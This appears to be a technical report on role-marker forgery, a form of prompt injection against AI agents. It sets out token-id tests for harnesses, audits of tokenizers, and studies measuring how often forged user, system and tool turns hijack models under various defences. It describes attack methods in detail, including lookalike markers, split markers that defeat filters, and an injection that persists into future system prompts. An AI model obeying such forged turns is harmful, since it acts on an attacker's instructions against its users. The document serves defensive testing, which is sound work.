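Labels that show where text came from can be lost when an agent saves a conversation and loads it again. If a harness stores a tool result as plain text inside a user message, third-party text in that result will appear as the user's words the next time the conversation is rendered. Labels can also be lost in compaction, in which a model summarises old turns to save space. The summary may repeat an injected instruction without the tags and warning that surrounded the original page, and the harness may insert the summary under its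 own heading.

OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* addresses part of this problem by removing a field of extra details from tool results before those results enter the transcript the model sees or the compaction input, so that less untrusted text returns later.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injection in a memory file or a saved workspace comes back every time the agent starts. MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page got the agent to run a script. The script added instructions to future system prompts, where they had the operator's authority.

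Text passed between agents raises the same question of trust. OpenClaw recommends that a separate agent with no tools, or with read-only access, summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. This limits what an injection can make the summarising agent do. But Anthropic points out that a harness may trust the summary more than a raw tool result because it came from one of its own agents, so an attacker's text can gain trust by passing through the summary. A cautious harness gives each summary the lowest trust level among its inputs and stores that label in a field next to the text. The same rule applies to memory files, which should record where each entry came from.

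### Separate fields and signed reasoning

A harness can avoid much of this parsing by storing reasoning, tool calls, tool results and visible text in separate fields, so that it never has to look for tags in saved text. Each tool result can also carry the id of the call that produced it, which lets the harness reject a saved result that matches no recorded call. That check would not catch the forged history in Choi and colleagues' attack on coding agents, because the forgery was part of the text of a genuine result.

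Some providers also protect the model's reasoning. Anthropic's API returns reasoning blocks with a signature and requires the harness to send them back unchanged while the model is using tools. Google's Gemini API uses encrypted "thought signatures" for a similar purpose, and OpenAI's Responses API can return encrypted reasoning to developers who store the conversation themselves. The harness passes these blocks along without interpreting them, and someone who edits a saved transcript cannot write a new block that the provider will accept.

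A valid signature shows only that the provider's model produced the reasoning. If a web page misled the model, the mistaken reasoning gets a valid signature too. The provider also doesn't check for signatures inside tool results, where an attacker can still write text that looks like reasoning. Chang and colleagues did this in some of their forged turns.

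## Testing whether untrusted text can become a role boundary

A test of whether a defence against forged turns works has to read the token ids that the server passed to the model. Logged text is not enough. If a web page contains "@@user@@", the harness logs the same eight characters whether the model received one reserved id or several subwords, because both decode to identical text. Pasting the logged prompt into a tokenizer encodes the text again, possibly with different settings from production. A tokenizer with default settings will return the reserved id even if the harness encoded the page safely, and one with "split_special_tokens" on may return subwords even if production used the default.

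Only the software that builds the prompt determines whether a marker becomes a control token, so a developer can check this exactly without judging the model's answer.

### The token-id test

The test compares two prompts that differ in one place, where the first has harmless text and the second has a role marker. If the second prompt contains more control tokens than the first, the typed marker has become a role boundary.

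1. Render a set of probe conversations that together use every feature of the agent, tokenize them, and collect the ids of all the added tokens that appear. These are the control ids the template emits.
2. List every slot where untrusted text can enter a prompt, such as a user message or a tool result.
3. For each slot, build a baseline prompt with a harmless word in the slot, send it through the production path and count each control id.
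4. Replace the harmless word with a marker, change nothing else, and count again.
5. Fail the test if the count of any control id has risen.

Let *C* be the set of control ids, as in the condition on the encoder, and let *n<sub>c</sub>(s, t)* be the number of times the id *c* appears when slot *s* holds the text *t*. With *h* as the harmless word, the test passes if

*n<sub>c</sub>(s, t)* ≤ *n<sub>c</sub>(s, h)* for every *c* in *C*, every slot *s* and every test string *t*.

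The first step is to take control ids from rendered conversations, as Yang and colleagues did, instead of searching the template's source code for marker strings. A source search would miss any marker that the template assembles from parts, for example by putting a role's name between two delimiters. The probe conversations should include a system message, several turns, reasoning, and a tool call with its result. They should also cover prompts with and without the generation prompt, which adds one more start marker in Hugging Face's example.

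Some templates reject unusual conversations. The template in Hugging Face's *chat_template.jinja* raises an error if the system message does not come first, and Zhan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1's template rejects an assistant message with more than one tool call. The suite should report such an error as a broken test. Otherwise, a prompt that was never built would count as a pass because it contains no forged markers.

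The ids from the probes are a minimum. For example, an image placeholder can crash an unpatched server but may not appear in any text-only probe. It is safer to add the rest of the tokenizer's added-token table to *C* and test those strings too.

### An example with invented counts

Suppose a conversation has a system message, a user's question, an assistant turn that calls a tool, the tool's result, and an open assistant turn for the reply. The template marks the start and end of each turn and puts a tag before the tool call. In each of three tests, the developer types a different marker into the tool result. The numbers below are invented counts of how many times the typed marker's own id appears in the whole prompt.

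| Marker typed into the tool result | Harmless baseline | Default encoding | Option on for the result | Content encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a user turn | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| End of a turn | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool-call tag, not declared special | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The default encoding fails all three tests. With "split_special_tokens" on, only the tool-call tag fails. The content encoder passes all three.

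The test counts each id separately because the total would stay the same if the typed text added one marker and caused the template to drop another. A falling count means that untrusted text changed how the template rendered the conversation, and a developer should find out why, even though the fall does not show a forged marker. A stricter test lists the control ids in the order they appear and requires the two lists to match.

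The harmless word in the baseline prompt should not be empty, because a template may leave out an empty field along with its markers. Both prompts also have to go through the same path with the same settings. docs.rs' *hf_chat_template* explains that some templates write the beginning-of-text token themselves and expect the tokenizer not to add another. If only one of the two prompts went through a tokenizer that adds it, that prompt's count would rise with no marker in the content, causing a false alarm.

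A test suite that always passes may be broken, so it needs one case that must fail. Encoding the same prompts with an ordinary tokenizer on default settings provides that case. Zhan and colleagues did a similar check in their experiments. Before running a model, they confirmed that the prompts meant to contain reserved ids in the tool result did contain them, and that the protected versions contained none.

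### Reading the ids on the production path

The tokenizer on a developer's laptop can differ from the server's in version, settings or template, so passing a test on the laptop is weak evidence that the same test would pass in production. A harness that encodes its own prompts can record the token ids just before sending them. If the server encodes the prompts, the server has to return the ids.

vLLM can return them. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that since version 0.10.2, a chat request can set "return_token_ids", and the response then includes the ids of the input after the template has run. The feature was built for training agents, where small differences in tokenization cause trouble, but it suits this test well because the request is an ordinary one. Limiting the reply to a single token keeps the cost low.

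vLLM also has a tokenization endpoint that accepts chat messages and can return each token's text beside its id. That makes a failure easy to read, since a forged marker appears as one whole string and a safe one as several fragments. The endpoint has its own defaults, however, including one that adds the generation prompt, and a harness may send production requests with different ones. It is convenient for daily work, with "return_token_ids" as the final check.

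The test must also use the same template as the server. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, this is either a template named at startup or the one that comes with the tokenizer. An administrator can also let callers send their own template with a request. This option is off by default and should stay off wherever untrusted users can reach the server, because someone who chooses the template can write any role boundary they like.

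Ideally, the test uses a fake tool that returns the marker and lets the harness process the result as usual, including any wrapping, truncation and storage. Sending a hand-made request straight to the server would miss a harness that pastes tool results into the user's message or decodes safe ids back to text.

### Which strings to try

In their audit of tokenizers, Yang and colleagues tested each marker's exact string alone, inside a sentence, with padding, repeated, and with line breaks around it. They also tested full-width and normalised Unicode forms. These variants are worth copying because each added token in Hugging Face's format has its own matching rules. A token can be set to match only as a separate word, to absorb adjacent spaces, or to match after the text has been normalised. A marker that stays ordinary text in the middle of a word may therefore become a control token on its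 own line.

A larger test by the same team used the 16,415 altered markers described earlier.

| Encoding | Altered markers that produced a reserved id |
|---|---|
| Default | 27.3% |
| "split_special_tokens" on | 5.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 0.0% |

The first figure probably overstates how well altered markers work. Most markers are plain ASCII, which Unicode normalisation leaves unchanged, so some of the "altered" strings were presumably exact copies. Yang and colleagues do not break the result down by type of change.

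With the option on, 18.3% of the altered markers still worked on Qwen3.8-27B. That model's template emits eight control tokens, six of which are not declared special. The other four models the team tested declare all of theirs, which would explain why the overall figure is so much lower. The zero for nameless tokenization follows from its design, but a test like this can still expose a mistake in the code that implements it.

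If the harness filters text, the suite should also include the split markers that defeat single-pass deletion, and the count should come after every string has passed through any later step that changes text.

### Where to put them

Yang and colleagues tested user messages only. In Zhan and colleagues' check of vLLM 0.11.0, typed markers became reserved ids in tool results as well. An agent has many more slots than these two:

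- tool results, including error messages and the text a tool returns when it finds nothing
- names and labels, such as file names, page titles, email senders and contact names
- tool descriptions and parameter names from outside servers
- the arguments of earlier tool calls, which a template writes back into the prompt
- memory files, summaries and saved conversations
- earlier assistant replies that quoted a page

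File names are easy to forget to test because a harness often treats them as its own data. When an agent lists the contents of a downloaded archive, it puts names chosen by a stranger into the prompt. Most operating systems allow brackets and vertical bars in file names, although Windows forbids several of these characters.

Each slot needs a second test a few turns later, because the harness may encode a new tool result safely but later reload it from a transcript as plain text. It also helps to save the session, restart the agent and count the control ids again, since the restored conversation should produce the same ids as the original.

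Eight control tokens, ten slots and seven variants make a manageable 560 short prompts, and the model doesn't have to write a full answer to any of them.

### Damage to harmless text

An encoder could pass every test so far by discarding text, so the suite also has to check that ordinary content survives. In a round-trip test, the harness encodes a text through the content path, decodes the ids and compares the result with the original byte by byte. Good samples include indented Python code, tabs, emoji, Vietnamese text with separately stored accents, and Persian text with zero-width characters. English prose alone would not reveal the faults that arise when a developer bypasses the tokenizer's earlier steps.

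Some tokenizers normalise accents before encoding, so the decoded bytes can differ slightly from the original even when the harness is working correctly. Comparing the token ids with those from the standard tokenizer avoids this problem, and the two lists should match for text without markers. An encoder that handles each span separately may add a token where two spans meet, but a developer can allow for differences only at those joins.

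If the harness uses a content encoder, text that contains markers should also be unchanged after the round trip. If the harness strips or masks markers instead, the test should check for the intended replacement.

### Boundaries that have no reserved id

The token-id test cannot detect a forged copy of the harness's own tags, such as `</page>`, because those tags have no reserved id. A separate test puts the closing tag into a page, renders the prompt and checks that it contains exactly one opening and one closing tag for each page. If the harness uses random delimiters, the test should put the delimiter from an earlier result into a new page and confirm that the harness has generated a different one. For a harness that removes copies of its tags, the variants that got past OpenClaw's filter are good additional test cases.

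Some templates, including Qwen3's and the one in *chat_template.jinja*, search assistant messages for a closing reasoning tag. They need another check, because a reply that quotes the tag can lose part of its text even if no control token is added. A developer can test for this by storing an assistant reply that quotes the tag, adding another user message, and checking that the whole reply still appears in the next prompt.

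The parser that reads the model's output needs its own tests, which can run on prepared text without a model. A developer registers a harmless tool that only records when it is called, then gives the parser an answer that quotes a call to that tool in a code block, in a sentence and in the model's reasoning. None of these quoted calls should trigger the tool. A genuine call in the proper format should trigger it once, which confirms that the parser can still detect calls.

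Repairs to saved conversations can also affect tool calls. In vllm-mlx, a separate server for models on Apple hardware, *vllm_mlx.engine.chat_template_safety* handles a case in which Qwen 3.6 writes a tool call without first closing its reasoning. The code inserts the missing closing tag just before the call so that the next prompt does not present the call as reasoning. This fixes a fault, but if the model was only thinking about a call, or quoting one from a page, the repaired history could make it look as if the model had made the call. A test with a quoted call in unclosed reasoning would show how the harness handles it.

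### When to run the suite again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tokenizer files, template, server and harness that was tested. Changing any of them can change the result, so the suite should run automatically before each release. It should also run when someone adds a tool, because a new tool usually adds new slots.

Server settings, like server versions, can change which strings the tokenizer treats as special tokens. For instance, vLLM registers an extra special token when an administrator enables a feature for sending embeddings (lists of numbers that stand in for tokens) as part of a prompt. The tokenizer then recognises a string that was ordinary text before, even though the model and server version are the same. A suite with a fixed list of markers would not test that string, so it is better to rebuild the list from the running server each time.

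A new model release does not always change the tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues note that GLM-4.6 has the same configuration as GLM-4.5. A developer could compare the files first, but the suite is so quick that it is simpler to run it anyway.

### Two audits of popular models

Two audits published in September 2026 applied tests like these to widely used models. They addressed different questions, but their figures are easy to confuse.

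Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code from the repository, which left 256. They counted a tokenizer as forgeable if any string in a user message produced one of the control ids that its template emits.

By default, all 256 were forgeable. With "split_special_tokens" on, 56.6% still were.

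| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0.0% |
| Google | 5 | 0.0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The percentages for the smaller groups come from very few tokenizers (IBM's 50% is three out of six). The option most often missed the opening and closing tags for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. An agent built on a Qwen model is therefore likely to have this gap even if its developer has followed the usual advice.

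Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so they grouped the ones that behaved identically, leaving 67 distinct configurations. They then encoded the text of every added token to find which ones the option leaves intact.

The researchers sorted these tokens by function, because model families write the same tag differently, and looked for those that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning. They counted a token only if an attacker could add it, meaning that its id appeared in the prompt when its text was placed in a message and was absent otherwise. They checked this in user, system and assistant messages and with a generation prompt.

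In 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models (64%), the option left at least one such token intact. The number of exposed tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10, and Qwen3 and Seed-OSS-36B had 6 each. Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 and both gpt-oss models had none, which agrees with the other audit's results for Meta and OpenAI. In four of the 400 models, the option also left a role marker intact, so a developer cannot assume that it covers even role markers.

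The three figures (56.6%, 64% and about half of configurations) measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted repositories, and a tokenizer failed if any of its template's control tokens got through. Zhan and colleagues counted only tool and reasoning tokens, and excluded any that the template would have written into that prompt anyway. They call their count a lower bound because an extra tool tag helps an attacker even when the prompt already has some. The count comparison in the token-id test would catch that case. The share of models is higher than the share of configurations because more models share the affected configurations, including Qwen's.

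Neither audit measured how many deployed agents are vulnerable. Both ranked models by downloads and left out tokenizers that need custom code. An agent's harness or server might also clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer. But for deployments that have never turned the option on, the relevant figure is Yang and colleagues' 100%.

### vLLM after version 0.11.0

Zhan and colleagues ran their vLLM check on version 0.11.0. The server has changed a good deal since, and its rendering code has moved to another part of the project, but the later code offers little reason to expect a different result. vLLM's shared rendering class turns the conversation into a prompt and passes the whole text to the tokenizer in one call. Nothing in that step separates a tool result from the template's own markers.

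Setting the splitting option, "split_special_tokens", might not help. vLLM ignores tokenization settings that its new code does not support and logs a warning. The supported settings include truncation, padding and lower case, but not "split_special_tokens". A developer who did not read the log could believe that the option was working.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), the advisory on the image-placeholder crash, indicates that vLLM releases up to 0.19.1 still interpreted typed special tokens as control tokens. It does not state that the fix in 0.20.0 keeps typed markers as ordinary text. It is reasonable to assume that any version of vLLM converts typed markers into control tokens until the token-id test shows otherwise.

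A passing test on one model does not cover the others on the same server, because vLLM has separate rendering modules for Mistral, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 models. For models that accept images, it also uses a different component to tokenize plain completion prompts. The same code skips tokenization if the caller has supplied token ids, which supports the advice to send ids when the harness can.

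Anyone testing image placeholders on vLLM should use a server that nobody depends on, in case it crashes.

### What a hosted service reveals

Providers that accept only strings usually hide token ids, so the token-id test cannot be used. They often show the number of input tokens, though, which can distinguish some cases. A marker that becomes a control token adds one token to the prompt, while the same marker split into subwords adds several.

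The difference in token count is large enough to measure. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, splitting the four markers of a forged turn added 7 or 8 tokens on GLM-4.5, 12 or 13 on Seed-OSS-36B, 15 to 17 on Qwen3 and 31 to 33 on Llama-3.1. Repeating a marker makes the difference clearer. A developer can send three versions of a message with 20 numbered lines: one unchanged, one with a marker at the end of each line, and one with a lookalike that differs from the marker by one letter. Dividing each increase over the unchanged version by 20 gives the number of tokens each copy adds.

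| Extra tokens per copy of the marker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None | the provider deletes it |
| About one | it becomes a control token, or a short placeholder replaces it |
| About as many as the lookalike | it stays ordinary text |
| No count, because the request fails | the provider rejects it |

Qwen3's start marker is one token when parsed as a marker and six when parsed as ordinary text, so 20 copies would add about 20 tokens or about 120. Token counts are less reliable than token ids, because a provider may count tokens before it cleans the text, or report an estimate. A bigger problem is that developers of closed models seldom publish their markers, so a tester may not know what to type. A string from the wrong template adds as many tokens as any other text of that length, so it will appear safe whether or not the real marker is. Markers from the same company's open models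 are a sensible first guess.

A second test is to ask the model to copy the marker. In Yang and colleagues' probe, models copied their own markers far more reliably when the markers were tokenized as subwords. If a hosted model repeats the lookalike perfectly but stops or leaves a gap at the real marker, the provider is probably removing the marker or converting it into a control token. But the same result could occur if the model produces the real control token in its reply, so the test can't establish how the provider processed the input.

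Commercial testing tools test the model's behaviour instead. Promptfoo's *Special Token Injection for LLMs* describes a plugin that generates messages containing forged turns and checks whether the reply includes a particular code word. The plugin covers ChatML and Llama markers, the "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels associated with Claude, and several generic tags. The listed formats do not include tool-call or tool-result tags, which were the markers most often exposed in the audits, and the plugin puts its attacks in user input. Someone testing an agent would need to add the missing tags and a way to deliver them through a tool.

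A behavioural test can mislead in either direction, because a model can ignore a genuine control token or follow a marker that arrived as ordinary text. Only a comparison with matched controls can separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the words. For a hosted service, the best a developer can do is combine the token counts, the copying test and the behavioural results, and repeat the tests regularly in case the provider changes its software.

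## How much attack success the defence removes

Two studies from September 2026 measured how many attacks safe encoding stops, and their main results seem to contradict each other. When Zhan and colleagues encoded forged markers as ordinary subwords, attack success fell by up to 66 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues did the same, a forged user turn still worked 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. Both teams ran open models themselves and sent the prompts as token ids, so a faulty encoder is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

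### Four versions of the same attack

Zhan and colleagues ran their main tests on InjecAgent. In each case, they replaced the harmless tool response with a forged block that closed the tool turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and then opened a user turn. They made four versions of the block.

| Condition | Text of the forged markers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
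| Reserved | the model's own markers | reserved ids |
| Split | the model's own markers | ordinary subwords |
| Matched | the model's own markers | reserved ids, with extra tokens elsewhere |
| Plaintext | plain labels such as "System:" | ordinary subwords |

Reserved corresponds to an unprotected server and Split to one that encodes the tool result safely. Comparing the two directly could mislead, because splitting the markers also adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour even when the text stays the same. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) shows that such alternative splits can get harmful requests past models' safety training.

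Random splitting also affects some models more than others. On a set of science questions, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 14.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B. An attack might therefore fail merely because the extra tokens confused the model, but it would still count as a success for the defence.

The Matched condition controls for this. It keeps the reserved ids and splits ordinary words near the start of the tool response until the prompt is exactly as long as the Split version. The identity gap is the difference between the two attack success rates:

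identity gap = success under Matched − success under Split.

Both versions have the same text and the same number of tokens, so the difference in their attack success rates measures how much the reserved ids help the attacker.

To check that a gap was not due to chance, Zhan and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the two versions had different outcomes. If *b* is the number of cases in which only Matched succeeded, *c* the number in which only Split did, and *n* the total number of cases, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the ids made no difference, each of the *b* + *c* cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For example, with invented counts of *b* = 70 and *c* = 38 in 400 cases, the gap is 8 percentage points, and 108 coin tosses would give a result at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time.

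Repeating the same run sometimes gave different results, because the server's arithmetic varied slightly with how it grouped requests. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed from one run to the next. The team therefore ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was significant in every run.

### Results on single tool calls

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for 400 cases of each type. In "direct harm" cases the attacker wants a harmful action, and in "data stealing" cases the attacker wants the user's data.

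| Model | Attack type | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
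| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched was always within 1.7 points of Reserved. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, removing the reserved ids stopped about half or more of the successful attacks. The 0.5-point gap for data stealing on Qwen3-8B was the only one that was not statistically significant.

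The identity gap can overstate the protection because an attacker can drop the markers. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, attacks with plain labels succeeded more often than attacks with split markers. For data stealing on Seed-OSS-36B, the attacker's best success rate among these versions therefore falls from 76.9% to 57.8%, a drop of 19 points instead of 39. An attacker who searches for substitute markers can regain even more of the lost success, as the next section explains.

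The gaps stayed large in several checks. Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens right next to the markers to test whether disruption there weakened the attack, and the gaps on those three models stayed above 40 points. On Llama-3.1, the gap was 55.0 points with a different inference program and 55.2 with vLLM on the same cases. The gaps were also large under a stricter definition of success, which required the attacker's call to include every required argument.

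### Qwen3 and the text of the markers

On Qwen3-8B, attack success is still about 50 points higher with split markers than with plain labels, so the model must be responding to the markers' text. Zhan and colleagues tested this by capitalising the first letter of each split marker, without changing its length or token count. Attack success fell by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 on every other model. The larger Qwen3-32B had an identity gap of 18.0 points for direct harm.

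Safe encoding reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B much more when the team turned off the reasoning that the model normally writes out before it acts. The gap for direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In a run that tested both settings on the same cases, success with reserved ids hardly changed (84.3% to 86.8%), while success with split markers fell from 74.7% to 35.7%. Most of the additional failures were replies with no tool call. Zhan and colleagues infer that a reserved id triggers the attack directly, whereas the model needs its reasoning to recognise a new turn from subwords.

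The gap also depends on what the attacker forges. A second block contained a forged assistant reply saying the tool call had worked, followed by a forged user request. On Qwen3-8B, this attack succeeded about 94% of the time whether or not the markers had reserved ids. A third block, which contained a forged system instruction and the start of an assistant turn agreeing to it, gave a gap of 18.8 points on the same model. On Llama-3.1, both blocks gave gaps within 4 points of the original 58.2.

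### Complete tasks and tool tags

Zhan and colleagues ran 409 pairs of user and injected tasks on AgentDojo, which counts only completed attacks. The identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. These gaps are smaller than most on InjecAgent, partly because the attack succeeds less often to begin with, leaving less to remove.

In a separate set of AgentDojo tasks, the relative reduction was often large.

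| Model and setting | Success with reserved ids | Success with split markers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, travel | 21.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, banking | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, banking | 28.1% | 7.5% |

Stopping the attack did not help Llama-3.1 complete the user's own tasks. Under attack, it completed 26.6% of banking tasks with reserved ids and 24.0% with split markers.

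Zhan and colleagues also built a forged block entirely from tool-protocol tokens, which closed the real tool result and opened a fake second one. On InjecAgent, the identity gap for this block was 9.4 points on Seed-OSS-36B, 11.7 on Qwen3-8B, 15.7 on GLM-4.5 and 19.9 on Qwen3-32B. The attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than the forged system turn across the four models. Still, the "split_special_tokens" option leaves these tokens intact, so a developer who relies on it does not get this part of the protection.

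### Where a marker's authority comes from

A reserved id affects the model only through the vector it selects. To study that vector, Zhan and colleagues took the Reserved prompts for all 510 direct-harm cases and changed only the vectors at the markers' positions. They used three kinds of replacement: the average of the vectors for the marker's subwords, the vector of the most similar ordinary token, and the vector of a different reserved token.

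| Input at the marker positions | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Average of its subwords' vectors | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Nearest ordinary token's vector | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Another reserved token's vector | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Split markers, for comparison | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1, the attack kept its full strength when the marker's vector was replaced with that of the nearest ordinary token, so it does not depend on the marker's particular id. Any vector close enough to the original has the same effect, but a blend of the subwords' vectors restores only part of it. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker cannot send vectors but can type an ordinary token.

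The Qwen3-8B results are harder to interpret because all the versions succeeded in 77% to 87% of cases, including the nearest ordinary vector, which has neither the reserved id nor the marker's spelling. Recognising the exact text therefore cannot fully explain these results.

The markers' authority probably comes from training. A base model has only learned to continue text, while instruction tuning teaches it to take part in conversations with role markers. Zhan and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models. Base models do not end their turns, which makes their tool calls hard to score, so the team gave each model the opening of a tool call and compared its logits (raw scores for possible next tokens) for the tool name. They subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool. The table shows how much higher this difference was under Matched than under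 Split.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A difference of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's. None of the base models clearly preferred the reserved markers, but tuning shifted all three towards them. This fits the idea that models learn to treat the reserved vector as the start of a new turn.

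However, the size of the shift is a poor guide to attack success. Seed-OSS-36B had the smallest tuned value in the table but an identity gap of 58.6 points on InjecAgent. The test supplies the start of a tool call, so it skips the model's decision about whether to call a tool. It also used Qwen3's tool-call format for every model, and Seed-OSS-36B may be unfamiliar with that format.

### Five attacks on a user message

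Yang and colleagues studied simpler tasks without agents. Five models had to classify a text's sentiment, judge whether one statement followed from another, or answer a question about a passage. The task was in the system message and the untrusted text was in the user message. The injected instruction was to ignore the task and print a fixed string, and an attack succeeded if the string appeared in the reply.

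Every attack used the same instruction, and only the markers around it changed. One attack had no markers, and another used misspelled copies of the model's turn markers. A third ended the real message, added a short assistant reply and put the instruction in a forged user turn. The other two used a forged system turn and a forged tool result. The table gives the average success rate of each attack under each defence, in per cent.

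| Attack | No defence | Strip | Mask | Escape | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Lookalike markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

For the forged user turn, text that looked like role markers raised the attack's success by 30.4 points over the bare instruction, and the reserved ids added another 7.1. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones without the reserved ids. This agrees with the argument by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, that models infer a speaker's role more from the style of the text than from its tags.

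Stripping and masking look better than nameless tokenization against the forged user turn, because they also remove the markers' text. But they damage legitimate text, and their advantage disappears once the attacker misspells the markers. Lookalike markers succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defence. An attacker who can choose among the five attacks therefore loses only 5 to 7 percentage points of success on average, whichever defence the harness uses. Deng and colleagues' tag filter was similarly weak, lowering Phantom's success on GPT-4.1 only from 75.97% to 74.03%.

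The measured reduction for forged tool results comes from a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, because only two of the five templates have a tool role and the attack never worked on the other model, Ministral-3-8B, without a defence. On Qwen3.8-27B, nameless tokenization cut the attack's success rate from 66.2% to 14.5%. But the bare instruction succeeded against that model 89.9% of the time, so an attacker would have had no reason to forge a tool result. Oddly, masking raised the forged tool result's success rate on Ministral-3-8B from zero to 76.7%.

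### Why the forged system turn became more effective

The average for the forged system turn hides large differences between models.

| Model | No defence | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 90.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 99.0% |

Yang and colleagues point out that without reserved ids, the forged text stays inside the user's message. This probably matters because the Llama-3.1 version of the attack ends by closing the forged system turn and opening an empty user turn. A model that treats these markers as turn boundaries has no new request to answer and may ignore the instruction. If the markers are ordinary text, the model receives a single user message with an instruction near the end, and follows it.

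Training can also reverse the effect. Yang and colleagues tested related checkpoints of another model, including one trained with ISE, a method that gives the model separate signals for instructions and data. Nameless tokenization cut the success rate of the forged system turn from 98.0% to 66.6% on the ordinary checkpoint, but raised it from 20.6% to 63.2% on the ISE-trained checkpoint.

None of this justifies letting forged markers keep their ids. On the three models where the forged system turn was weak, the attacker could have used a forged user turn instead, which succeeded at least 99.7% of the time without a defence.

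### Adding a warning to the system message

Yang and colleagues repeated most of the attacks with a warning in the system message that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. With the warning, safe encoding made a much bigger difference on two of the models.

| Model | No markers | Lookalike markers | Forged user turn, no defence | Forged user turn, nameless tokenization |
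|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the warning stopped nearly all the plain injections but almost none of the forged user turns. Adding nameless tokenization cut the forged turns' success by about 48 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 76 on Ministral-3-8B. Lookalikes succeeded at most about 54% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 23% on Ministral-3-8B, so the defence still reduced attack success on these two models even if the attacker could switch to lookalikes. The warning had no useful effect on GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemma-4-31B resisted most attacks with the warning alone.

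With the warning, forged tool results succeeded against Qwen3.8-27B 53.4% of the time with no defence, 51.0% with stripping, 22.3% with masking, 3.0% with escaping and 0.7% with nameless tokenization. The bare instruction was again the better attack, with a success rate of 65.2%.

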